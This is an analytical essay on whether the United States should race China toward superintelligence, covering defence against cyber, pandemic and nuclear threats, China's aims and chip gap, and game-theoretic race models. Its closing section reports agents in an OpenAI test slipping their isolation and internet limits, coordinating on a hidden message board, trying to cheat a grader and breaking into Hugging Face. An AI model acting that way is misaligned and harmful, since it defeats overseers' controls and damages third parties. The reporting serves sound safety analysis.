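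If a hostile government were the first to find a serious weakness in encryption, it could keep the discovery secret and read its rivals' messages. It would therefore matter who found the weakness first, which may not be true of ordinary software flaws, because older models can find those too. But an early discovery would protect only those who replaced their encryption in response. Banks, telephone companies and government departments take years to do that, and they could start once a warning was published, whichever country had made the discovery.

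### Pandemics

Once someone has written a software fix, copying it costs almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

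Better AI might also shorten the other stages of vaccine development, for example by predicting which vaccines will fail before anyone tests them on people. But it can't make immune systems respond faster, and factories would still have to make the doses. Attackers have much less to produce, because a contagious virus makes its own copies. If AI ever gave small groups the skill they lack, a country with the best model in the world could still wait months for a defence.

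Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growing investment eventually favours a defender who can cover every route of attack. They suggest attacks with pathogens as a subject for later research, but their argument gives some guidance here too. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against every virus that someone might design, but clean indoor air and good masks cover many routes at once because they work even against new airborne diseases. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and cities can test sewage for signs of an outbreak. These measures need money and organisation far more than frontier AI. A very advanced model might help most by recognising a dangerous sequence that is on nobody's list, or by designing a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses.

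### Nuclear forces

The main fear about a rival state is that superintelligence would give it a decisive strategic advantage. A country with nuclear weapons deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways AI might undermine this deterrence. It could find a country's submarines and mobile launchers, so an enemy could destroy them all at once, or make a missile shield that nothing gets through.

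The political scientist James Fearon doubts that either would work. According to Rendall and colleagues, his *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution* (2025) argues that states have countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country that feared for its missiles could build more of them, move them more often or surround them with decoys. They also cite him among the sceptics who point out that a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production. An AI might design a perfect submarine detector in an afternoon, but a navy would need years to build and deploy enough of them, and its rival could watch it doing so.

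Simple arithmetic lends Fearon some support. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a model in which a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, dividing them evenly. If *A* missiles arrive, the defender fires *D* interceptors and each interceptor hits its target with probability *P*, then on average this many missiles get through:

*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D* ÷ *A*)

Suppose the same formula held for a country that had 200 interceptors, each of which worked 90 per cent of the time, and faced 100 warheads. On average, one warhead would get through. If the enemy doubled its warheads to 200 and the country added no interceptors, 20 would get through. If the country doubled its interceptors too, two would. The country gets no safer when both sides spend more, unlike a defender of software, who may eventually find nearly every flaw. The two researchers therefore think that missile defence probably favours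 attack at every scale, and a nuclear deterrent depends on missiles getting through.

A superintelligence could make interceptors more accurate as well as more numerous, and the formula puts no limit on how accurate they might become. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI could prevent the enemy's missiles from launching by sabotaging the computers that control them. Nobody can test Fearon's claim before a superintelligence exists. But his argument shows that a large advantage in intelligence would not necessarily give a country the power to disarm a nuclear state.

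If he is right, the case for leading in AI is weaker for countries that already have secure nuclear weapons. Submarines that the enemy can't find would protect the United States from Chinese conquest even if China's AI were better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing an AI race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if winning doesn't bring domination, because the other countries could resist together and might later catch up. Nuclear weapons still wouldn't help against theft, blackmail by criminals or slow economic decline, and countries without them would need an ally's protection.

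A missile shield could also worsen the security dilemma. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence, and that defensive ones such as anti-missile systems can be very destabilising. A perfect shield around America, for example, would let an American president attack others without fear of retaliation.

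### Protection without a lead

Much of what protects a country uses older AI or no AI at all. The table compares what the most advanced model could add with what a country could do without it. The entries are judgements about protection from an attack once it comes.

| Threat | What the most advanced AI could add | What a country can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finds subtle flaws before attackers do and proves important code safe | Find ordinary flaws with older models, install repairs quickly and keep offline backups |
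| Broken encryption | Gives early warning of a new method of attack | Replace old encryption on the strength of published warnings |
| Engineered pandemic | Speeds up the design of tests, drugs and vaccines | Clean indoor air, stockpile masks, check DNA orders and keep spare factories ready |
| Military domination | Improves weapons, intelligence and planning | Keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack, or an ally that has them |
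| Foreign influence campaigns | Spots networks of false accounts sooner | Teach editors to check who is supplying a story |
| Seizure of power at home | Little, and it could help the plotters | Divide control of AI among several institutions and keep people in the chain of command |

Even Anthropic, which sells advanced models, recommends many of the cheaper measures. In its May report, the company advises network operators to require a second proof of identity at login, set up systems securely from the start and keep full records of activity. These steps still work when a software patch arrives late.

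Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend this approach more generally in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A resilient society can absorb an attack and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can treat patients using paper records for a week is safer from extortion, whoever attacks and whichever AI model they use. Resilience also avoids the danger of building another powerful AI system, and it gives rivals little to fear.

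Glasswing supports the three researchers' view of what limits defenders. Mythos found flaws far faster than people could check and fix them, so a better model would mostly have added to the backlog. Paying more maintainers would probably have done more good. Many of the partners already use Mythos to draft fixes, and later models may both write and test them, but someone still has to approve changes to critical software, such as the software that runs a power station.

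Slow organisations are a problem for resilience too. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace its computers. During that gap AI favours the attacker, which would hurt a country that relied on resilience alone. A lead in AI can shorten the gap if the country uses the extra months to repair software, replace encryption and prepare factories. If it uses them to train the next model and then sells that model to everyone, attackers will soon have better tools to use against hospitals that still have old computers.

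Resilience also does little against a harm that leaves nobody able to recover. Offline backups and clean air would not stop a state that could disarm every rival. Equally advanced AI might be the only protection against such a state, so the second premise matters most in this case, which is also the case with the least evidence for it.

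## Would China build superintelligence if the United States held back?

The argument's first premise is that hostile actors will have dangerous AI whatever one country does. For China and superintelligence, this is true only if Chinese leaders or companies want to build it, have the means, and could succeed without American developers' advances to follow.

### What China wants

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage in support of their own view. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

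*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, also traces how technology companies spread the story. One of the co-authors recounts the findings in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Companies have used the story to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

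Chinese plans and spending are better evidence of China's aims than American companies' claims. The AI Plus initiative, China's main national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through factories, public services and the rest of the economy, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

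Other evidence suggests greater ambition. The same Five-Year Plan includes a call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, which *The Global Implications of China's 5-Year Plan AI Ambitions* describes as more aggressive than the language of earlier plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

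Chinese companies have spent far less on building superintelligence than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this may reflect a shortage of money and chips more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories that have so little of it. If she is right, China's modest aims could grow once it has more chips.

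Chinese officials describe AI as a contest between states. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called it "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" in an essay translated by Cowhig (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). He wants China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and make a "systemic leap" in its AI capabilities, with security as a baseline requirement. In April he had described military AI as a key front in the rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

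Yet the dangers in Chen's September essay are mostly familiar. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warnings about hostile forces spreading political rumours and about AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems. The essay never mentions human extinction, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out. A security minister who doesn't think about superintelligence has little reason to race towards it, but also little reason to stop a Chinese company that comes close to building it.

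President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same speech, he said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability. His demand for control would rule out a system that nobody could control, but Beijing could still build one that it wrongly believed it could control. A speech to foreign guests also commits a government to very little. Still, the Communist Party has an obvious interest in preventing anything from escaping its authority, so Xi may well mean what he said.

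China might not slow down even if the United States did. Rapley (2026) reports in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that the Chinese authorities say the United States is welcome to slow down if it fears its own systems, but they don't intend to do the same. Rapley compares America to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. If China kept its present pace, its efforts would still fall well short of a race for superintelligence.

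China's aims could also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on how the leadership saw the country's economy and technological position. American behaviour affects that view. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that Washington's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a commentary on China-US Focus called the moment a "strategic juncture" for breaking Western technological monopolies.

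On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final scores, American restraint is the better choice if it reduces by more than a third the chance that China races to build superintelligence. Speeches and plans are not enough to estimate that effect precisely, but they suggest that China has not yet committed itself to such a race, so American conduct could still influence its decision.

### How far behind China is

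Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent.

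Two months later, no Chinese model was in the top ten of an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and the best American one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The gap had grown from four points in January to 18. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks for AI agents, both areas where Chinese models are weaker. But the best American score also rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one.

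Tests that nearly all the top models pass make the gap between American and Chinese models look small, and developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen. The newer index is therefore probably a better guide to general ability, but a score doesn't show how long China would need to catch up.

According to Epoch AI, a research group, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The delay in hacking ability has been similar. In an official American and British assessment in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was released in October and performed about as well on three new simulated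 networks as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). The tests were different, but they show how a large difference in scores can amount to a delay of only a few months.

The delay may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says it could reach nine months. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they could understate the American lead.

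### Chips and export controls

The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy to do the same work. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at Horinger, even if everything else were equal.

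Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so a follower doesn't have to match the leader's hardware. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a developer with 7 per cent of the leader's computing power could repeat the leader's work, as quickly as the leader did, after about two and a half years. Chinese models have followed much sooner than that, so their developers must have had more than 7 per cent of the leaders' computing power or have learned a great deal from them.

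Some of the extra computing power came from American chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes Nvidia chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rented in data centres just outside it. Smuggling is hard to measure, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain Nvidia chips. He said the company had complied with export controls (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

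In November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the overseas rentals. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has been delayed. Tencent has also postponed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

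American policymakers have argued about chip controls since the United States introduced broad ones in October 2022. Supporters want to deny China the means to build frontier AI. David Sacks argues that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a stronger reason to make its own. The Trump administration has pursued both ideas, and has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Phenomenal World (2025) suggests that the earlier restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

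Huawei's progress gives Sacks's argument some support. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, but using Huawei chips for it frees other chips for training. The delays in November suggest that Huawei can't yet replace what China has lost. Controls may therefore slow China for several years but make it harder to slow afterwards.

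### How followers catch up

A follower saves money and time because the leader has already found out what works. When a laboratory publishes a new training method, others can use it without paying for the failed experiments that came before it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them and run the model or build on it. Even a secretive company shows rivals what is possible when it releases a product.

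Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, perhaps on programming or mathematics, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can gain skills that cost the original developer far more to create, although it usually won't surpass the original model by imitation alone. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the shortage of chips (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

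American companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and showing less of a model's reasoning, but they can't prevent it completely while they sell the public access to their models. Stealing a model's weights would help a follower even more than distillation because it would provide the whole model, though the follower would still need chips to run it.

Knowledge also flows out of China. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. If American companies held back and Chinese ones moved ahead, the Americans could learn from the Chinese models for as long as Beijing allowed their publication.

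How much American restraint would delay China depends on how much China relies on following. In a simple model, China reaches superintelligence at whichever of these dates comes first:

- the date the United States gets there, plus the time China needs to copy it
- the date China would get there alone

Suppose that American companies would need three years to build superintelligence at full speed and six if they held back, and that China could copy their work in six months. The table shows the results in years from now.

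| Time China would need alone | China finishes if the US goes at full speed | China finishes if the US holds back | Who is first if the US holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.5 | 4 | China, by two years |
| 6 years | 3.5 | 6 | Neither |
| 10 years | 3.5 | 6.5 | The US, by six months |

If China needed ten years to build superintelligence on its own, American restraint would give the whole world three more years to prepare and keep the United States ahead. Racing would bring Chinese superintelligence three years closer. If China needed only four years, restraint would delay the first superintelligence by one year, and China would build it. The model is crude because American discoveries would also speed up China's research, but it shows why people who agree about Beijing's intentions can still disagree about slowing down.

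The record since 2023 suggests that China has mostly followed the United States. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones while both have improved greatly, and a country working alone with so much less computing power would probably have fallen further behind each year. This isn't proof, because an independent developer that improved as fast as the Americans would also stay a few months behind. Chinese laboratories can clearly do original work, since researchers elsewhere have adopted training methods that DeepSeek published.

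The effect of American restraint also depends on what China needs from the United States. If it mainly needs chips, Washington can slow it with export controls while American companies continue at full speed. If it mainly needs American models to learn from, slower American AI development would slow China too, but more than one company would have to hold back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all ten top places on the Artificial Analysis index, so if one of them stopped, Chinese developers could learn from the other two.

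### Evidence that would settle the matter

In November 2026, Washington restricted rented chips and American companies tightened their defences against distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. These measures are a rough test of how much China depends on American help. If Chinese models fall well over a year behind on unpublished questions, their developers needed the chips or the answers they have lost. If the gap stays near seven months, they can probably keep going without American help. A wider gap wouldn't by itself show whether chips or distillation had mattered more, because both measures came in the same month. Comparing Chinese laboratories that had similar chips but relied on distillation to different degrees would help to separate the two.

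A Chinese model that matched the best American models after training entirely on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence that China's progress is independent of the United States. So would a Chinese laboratory demonstrating an important ability before any American company had it, since that would be hard to explain as copying.

A change in Beijing's intentions would probably also leave traces. The government might gather the country's best chips into one project, order laboratories to stop publishing their models, or restrict leading researchers' travel. Foreign intelligence agencies could miss some of this, but a data centre large enough to rival Colossus 2 would be hard to hide. The timing would matter too, because American politicians have armed against an imaginary lead before, when they feared a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s. A Chinese project that began only after the United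 States had sped up might be a reaction to an American race, but one that began while American companies were holding back would make the first premise much harder to deny.

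## Why would racing make AI more dangerous?

If the United States and China raced to superintelligence, both would build it in a hurry. The third premise is that building AI adds less danger than it removes, and the hurry could add enough danger to make that false.

### How hurry cuts into safety

Researchers learn to align a model partly by studying it, and a race gives them less time to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to work with each model before a more capable one replaces it. If new models arrived every six months instead of every year, a team that needed nine months to find out why a model deceives its users would finish after that model had been replaced. Hiring twice as many researchers would make up for some of the lost time, but some faults appear only after months of use.

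Supporters of faster development reply that alignment research needs capable models. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. This is a good objection to stopping AI development altogether but a weaker one to slowing it, because a slower developer still reaches each level of capability and has longer to study it.

Racing also changes what people work on. An engineer who spends a week testing a model for dangerous behaviour can't spend the same week making it more capable, and companies have to divide their chips in the same way. OpenAI once promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Competition could explain that decision, but the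 company may also have changed its mind about the research.

A company in a race has good reason to keep its discoveries secret, including discoveries about what goes wrong. Its rivals may then repeat its mistakes, and legislators can't respond to dangers they haven't been told about. Several of the dangers need political remedies, because better alignment methods won't keep AI away from criminals or settle how much authority governments should hand over to machines. Racing leaves less time to work out those remedies, since parliaments can't speed up to match the laboratories. Rival governments also find it harder to warn each other of accidents or agree on limits when each thinks the other is trying to dominate it.

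Safety tests protect people only if a developer can stop when a test goes badly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this point from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the ability to stop "capability restraint". In his simple picture, a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level the developer knows how to control. Racing makes systems more capable faster, leaves less time to improve control, and makes it harder to stop when systems exceed that level.

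In a race, the least cautious competitor can set the pace for the others. Suppose three companies each plan three months of tests before a release, and one cuts its tests to a month. The other two can release two months later and lose customers, or they can cut their own tests. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to weaken safety rules for the same reason. They also argue that states that don't use AI to accumulate power will lose influence to states that do, and that this could end in catastrophe even if every system does what its owner wants.

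### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals would give up in a simplified race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

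A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival building AI safely at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options. It can concede, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* on average, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Conceding is at least as good when

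(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, without the follower overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2 without risking defeat, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises that limit to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

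The two teams can reach an 80 per cent chance of disaster in small steps, even though neither wants it. If both start completely safe, the follower can take first place by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. The leader then gives up a little safety to get back in front, the follower gives up a little more, and so on. With enmity of 1, they stop only when the follower has no precautions left to drop.

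In this model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would delay an American company by 30 months, its six-month lead over China would be 0.2. If they would delay it by only six months, the same lead would be 1, and the company could be completely safe even against a bitter enemy. Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, so nobody knows whether a six-month lead is comfortable or nearly useless.

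Enmity depends partly on what people believe about a rival. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins corresponds to an enmity close to 1. In the model, this belief makes disaster more likely whether or not it is true, because the teams act on it.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. The second case is less strange than it sounds, since a laboratory can know its budget without knowing how hard it is to build AGI. The three researchers drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks compared with what it can gain by being good at building AI. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

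| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that can't tell whether it is behind, or whether a rival is close, has less reason to gamble. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that danger grows the more teams know about one another. This is true in the fourth row but false in the second, where two teams are safer if they know each other's capability than if each knows only its own. The body of the paper acknowledges such exceptions when *µ* and enmity are both low. A team that knows it is far ahead has less reason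 to cut corners, whereas a weak team that knows only its own capability may cut them even when its rival is weaker still.

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone knows everyone's capability, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

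### When rivals learn as they race

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't wait to learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait. Each state's knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels, and a state that reaches the third can use the technology without danger. Until then, it can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. Using the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

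A follower in an AI race has no reason to gamble if it is hopelessly behind, but it may use a technology it barely understands if it has a fair chance of winning and a strong fear of losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so it would take smaller risks. A tie can therefore be safer than a race in which the follower is behind but could still win. When enmity is only moderate, the follower waits while it is behind, and the danger grows if it draws level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, by contrast, a smaller lead never makes the leader safer.

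If two tied states both wait until one of them has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e* ÷ 2, where *e* is the level of enmity. Suppose that using the weaker version now would end the race with probability *a*, including a probability *d* of disaster. A state does better by using it if *a* × *e* ÷ 2 is greater than *d*. With enmity of 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance of ending the race, it will accept any risk of disaster below 5 per cent. Both states would be safer if they waited, but each fears that the other will master the technology first.

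The result is relevant to America's chip controls. China might become more reckless if the controls left it a little behind and desperate, but it might stop competing if they left it with no chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing too general a lesson from this. They think reducing enmity may be better than trying to engineer a safe gap between rivals.

A leader may also hurry because it fears the follower will be careless. If the leader wins quickly, the follower never gets the chance to cause a disaster. AI companies reason the same way when they say they must build advanced AI before somebody less careful does. In the model, this can be a sensible choice for the leader, but it means taking a larger risk now to avoid one the rival might take later.

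Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous, because states then use powerful versions they would otherwise not have used. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the follower starts one level behind. Both states always use their most powerful version if the chance of each use causing disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the follower holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall, though research that almost eliminated the risk would still help. Bitter enemies use the powerful version anyway, so for them even small improvements are more likely to reduce the danger.

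### When luck helps to decide the winner

Emery, Park and Trager (2022) say in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Armstrong and colleagues' result about information depends on assuming that the team with the best score always wins, however small its advantage, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A later version of the paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), relaxes both assumptions.

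Performance is again capability minus safety, but luck now plays a part. If two states have performance *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If the first state's performance is better by 0.1, it has a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62 per cent when *m* is 5 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. A state gains little by cutting corners when luck matters a lot, so less decisive races are usually safer.

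Luck also affects whether openness makes the race safer. In an example with enmity at 0.9, letting states know each other's capability, rather than only their own, raises the danger when *m* is above 6 and lowers it when *m* is below 6. States compete harder when they learn they are close and relax when they learn they are far apart, and which effect is larger depends on how much a small advantage is worth. AI companies can see roughly where they stand from public tests of their models. Whether this makes them more or less careful depends on how much luck remains in AI research, which nobody has measured.

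If the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous. Each state benefits less from its own precautions because a careless rival might ruin it anyway, and losers tend to be weaker states that take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state takes fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing another careful one.

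### What the results depend on

In all these models, precautions lower a competitor's chance of winning, and losing to a rival leaves it much worse off. If safer AI also worked better, or if customers refused to buy unsafe AI, a company could gain by being careful. If finishing second were almost as good as winning, nobody would have much reason to take risks. Competitors in the models also know how likely a disaster is. Real governments may think the danger is science fiction and so take fewer precautions than these calculations suggest, even without a rival.

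Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any developer who goes slowly enough can be completely safe. In their model, a single team with no rivals would never cause a disaster, so all the danger comes from competition. Real developers have no guarantee that going slowly will keep them safe. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If even the most careful developer had a 30 per cent chance of disaster, and racing raised it to 50 per cent, racing would account for only 20 of those percentage points. The models explain why racing adds danger, but their percentages are illustrative and can't show how much it would add in reality.

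The most reliable result is that, in all three models, more enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. The effects of a close race, more information or better safety research depend on the details of the model.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured how well several models could hack, and that a model OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and left one another messages on an improvised board.

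OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which counts about 1,200 agents on the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat. Some of their tasks were impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automatic grader would check their method. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for solutions. The attack could not have improved their scores, because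 the grader did not check how they got their answers. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, while others refused to take part.

This was a serious alignment failure but not a loss of control, because people stopped the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goals. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, which would have taught the models to do more of it.

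People at OpenAI had made mistakes too. The company ran the test without the protections it uses for customers. In a later experiment, the instructions and software around ordinary ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. The company also didn't use its system for monitoring models' reasoning during the test. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

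Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the system the agents had been using, which erased their messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new message board.

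### Did competition cause it?

Neither OpenAI nor METR names competition as a cause of the incident. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing the failure as technical. METR is more independent, but it studied the agents' behaviour, not how OpenAI investigated the incident or planned to prevent another.

Some of OpenAI's decisions are what one would expect in a race. It had not yet extended its good safety tools to all its tests, and staff let a test continue after a warning. But each decision has another plausible explanation. OpenAI reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, which a developer without rivals would also need to know. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Large organisations often fail to pass on warnings, with or without competitors. The test included impossible tasks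 because its designers made a mistake.

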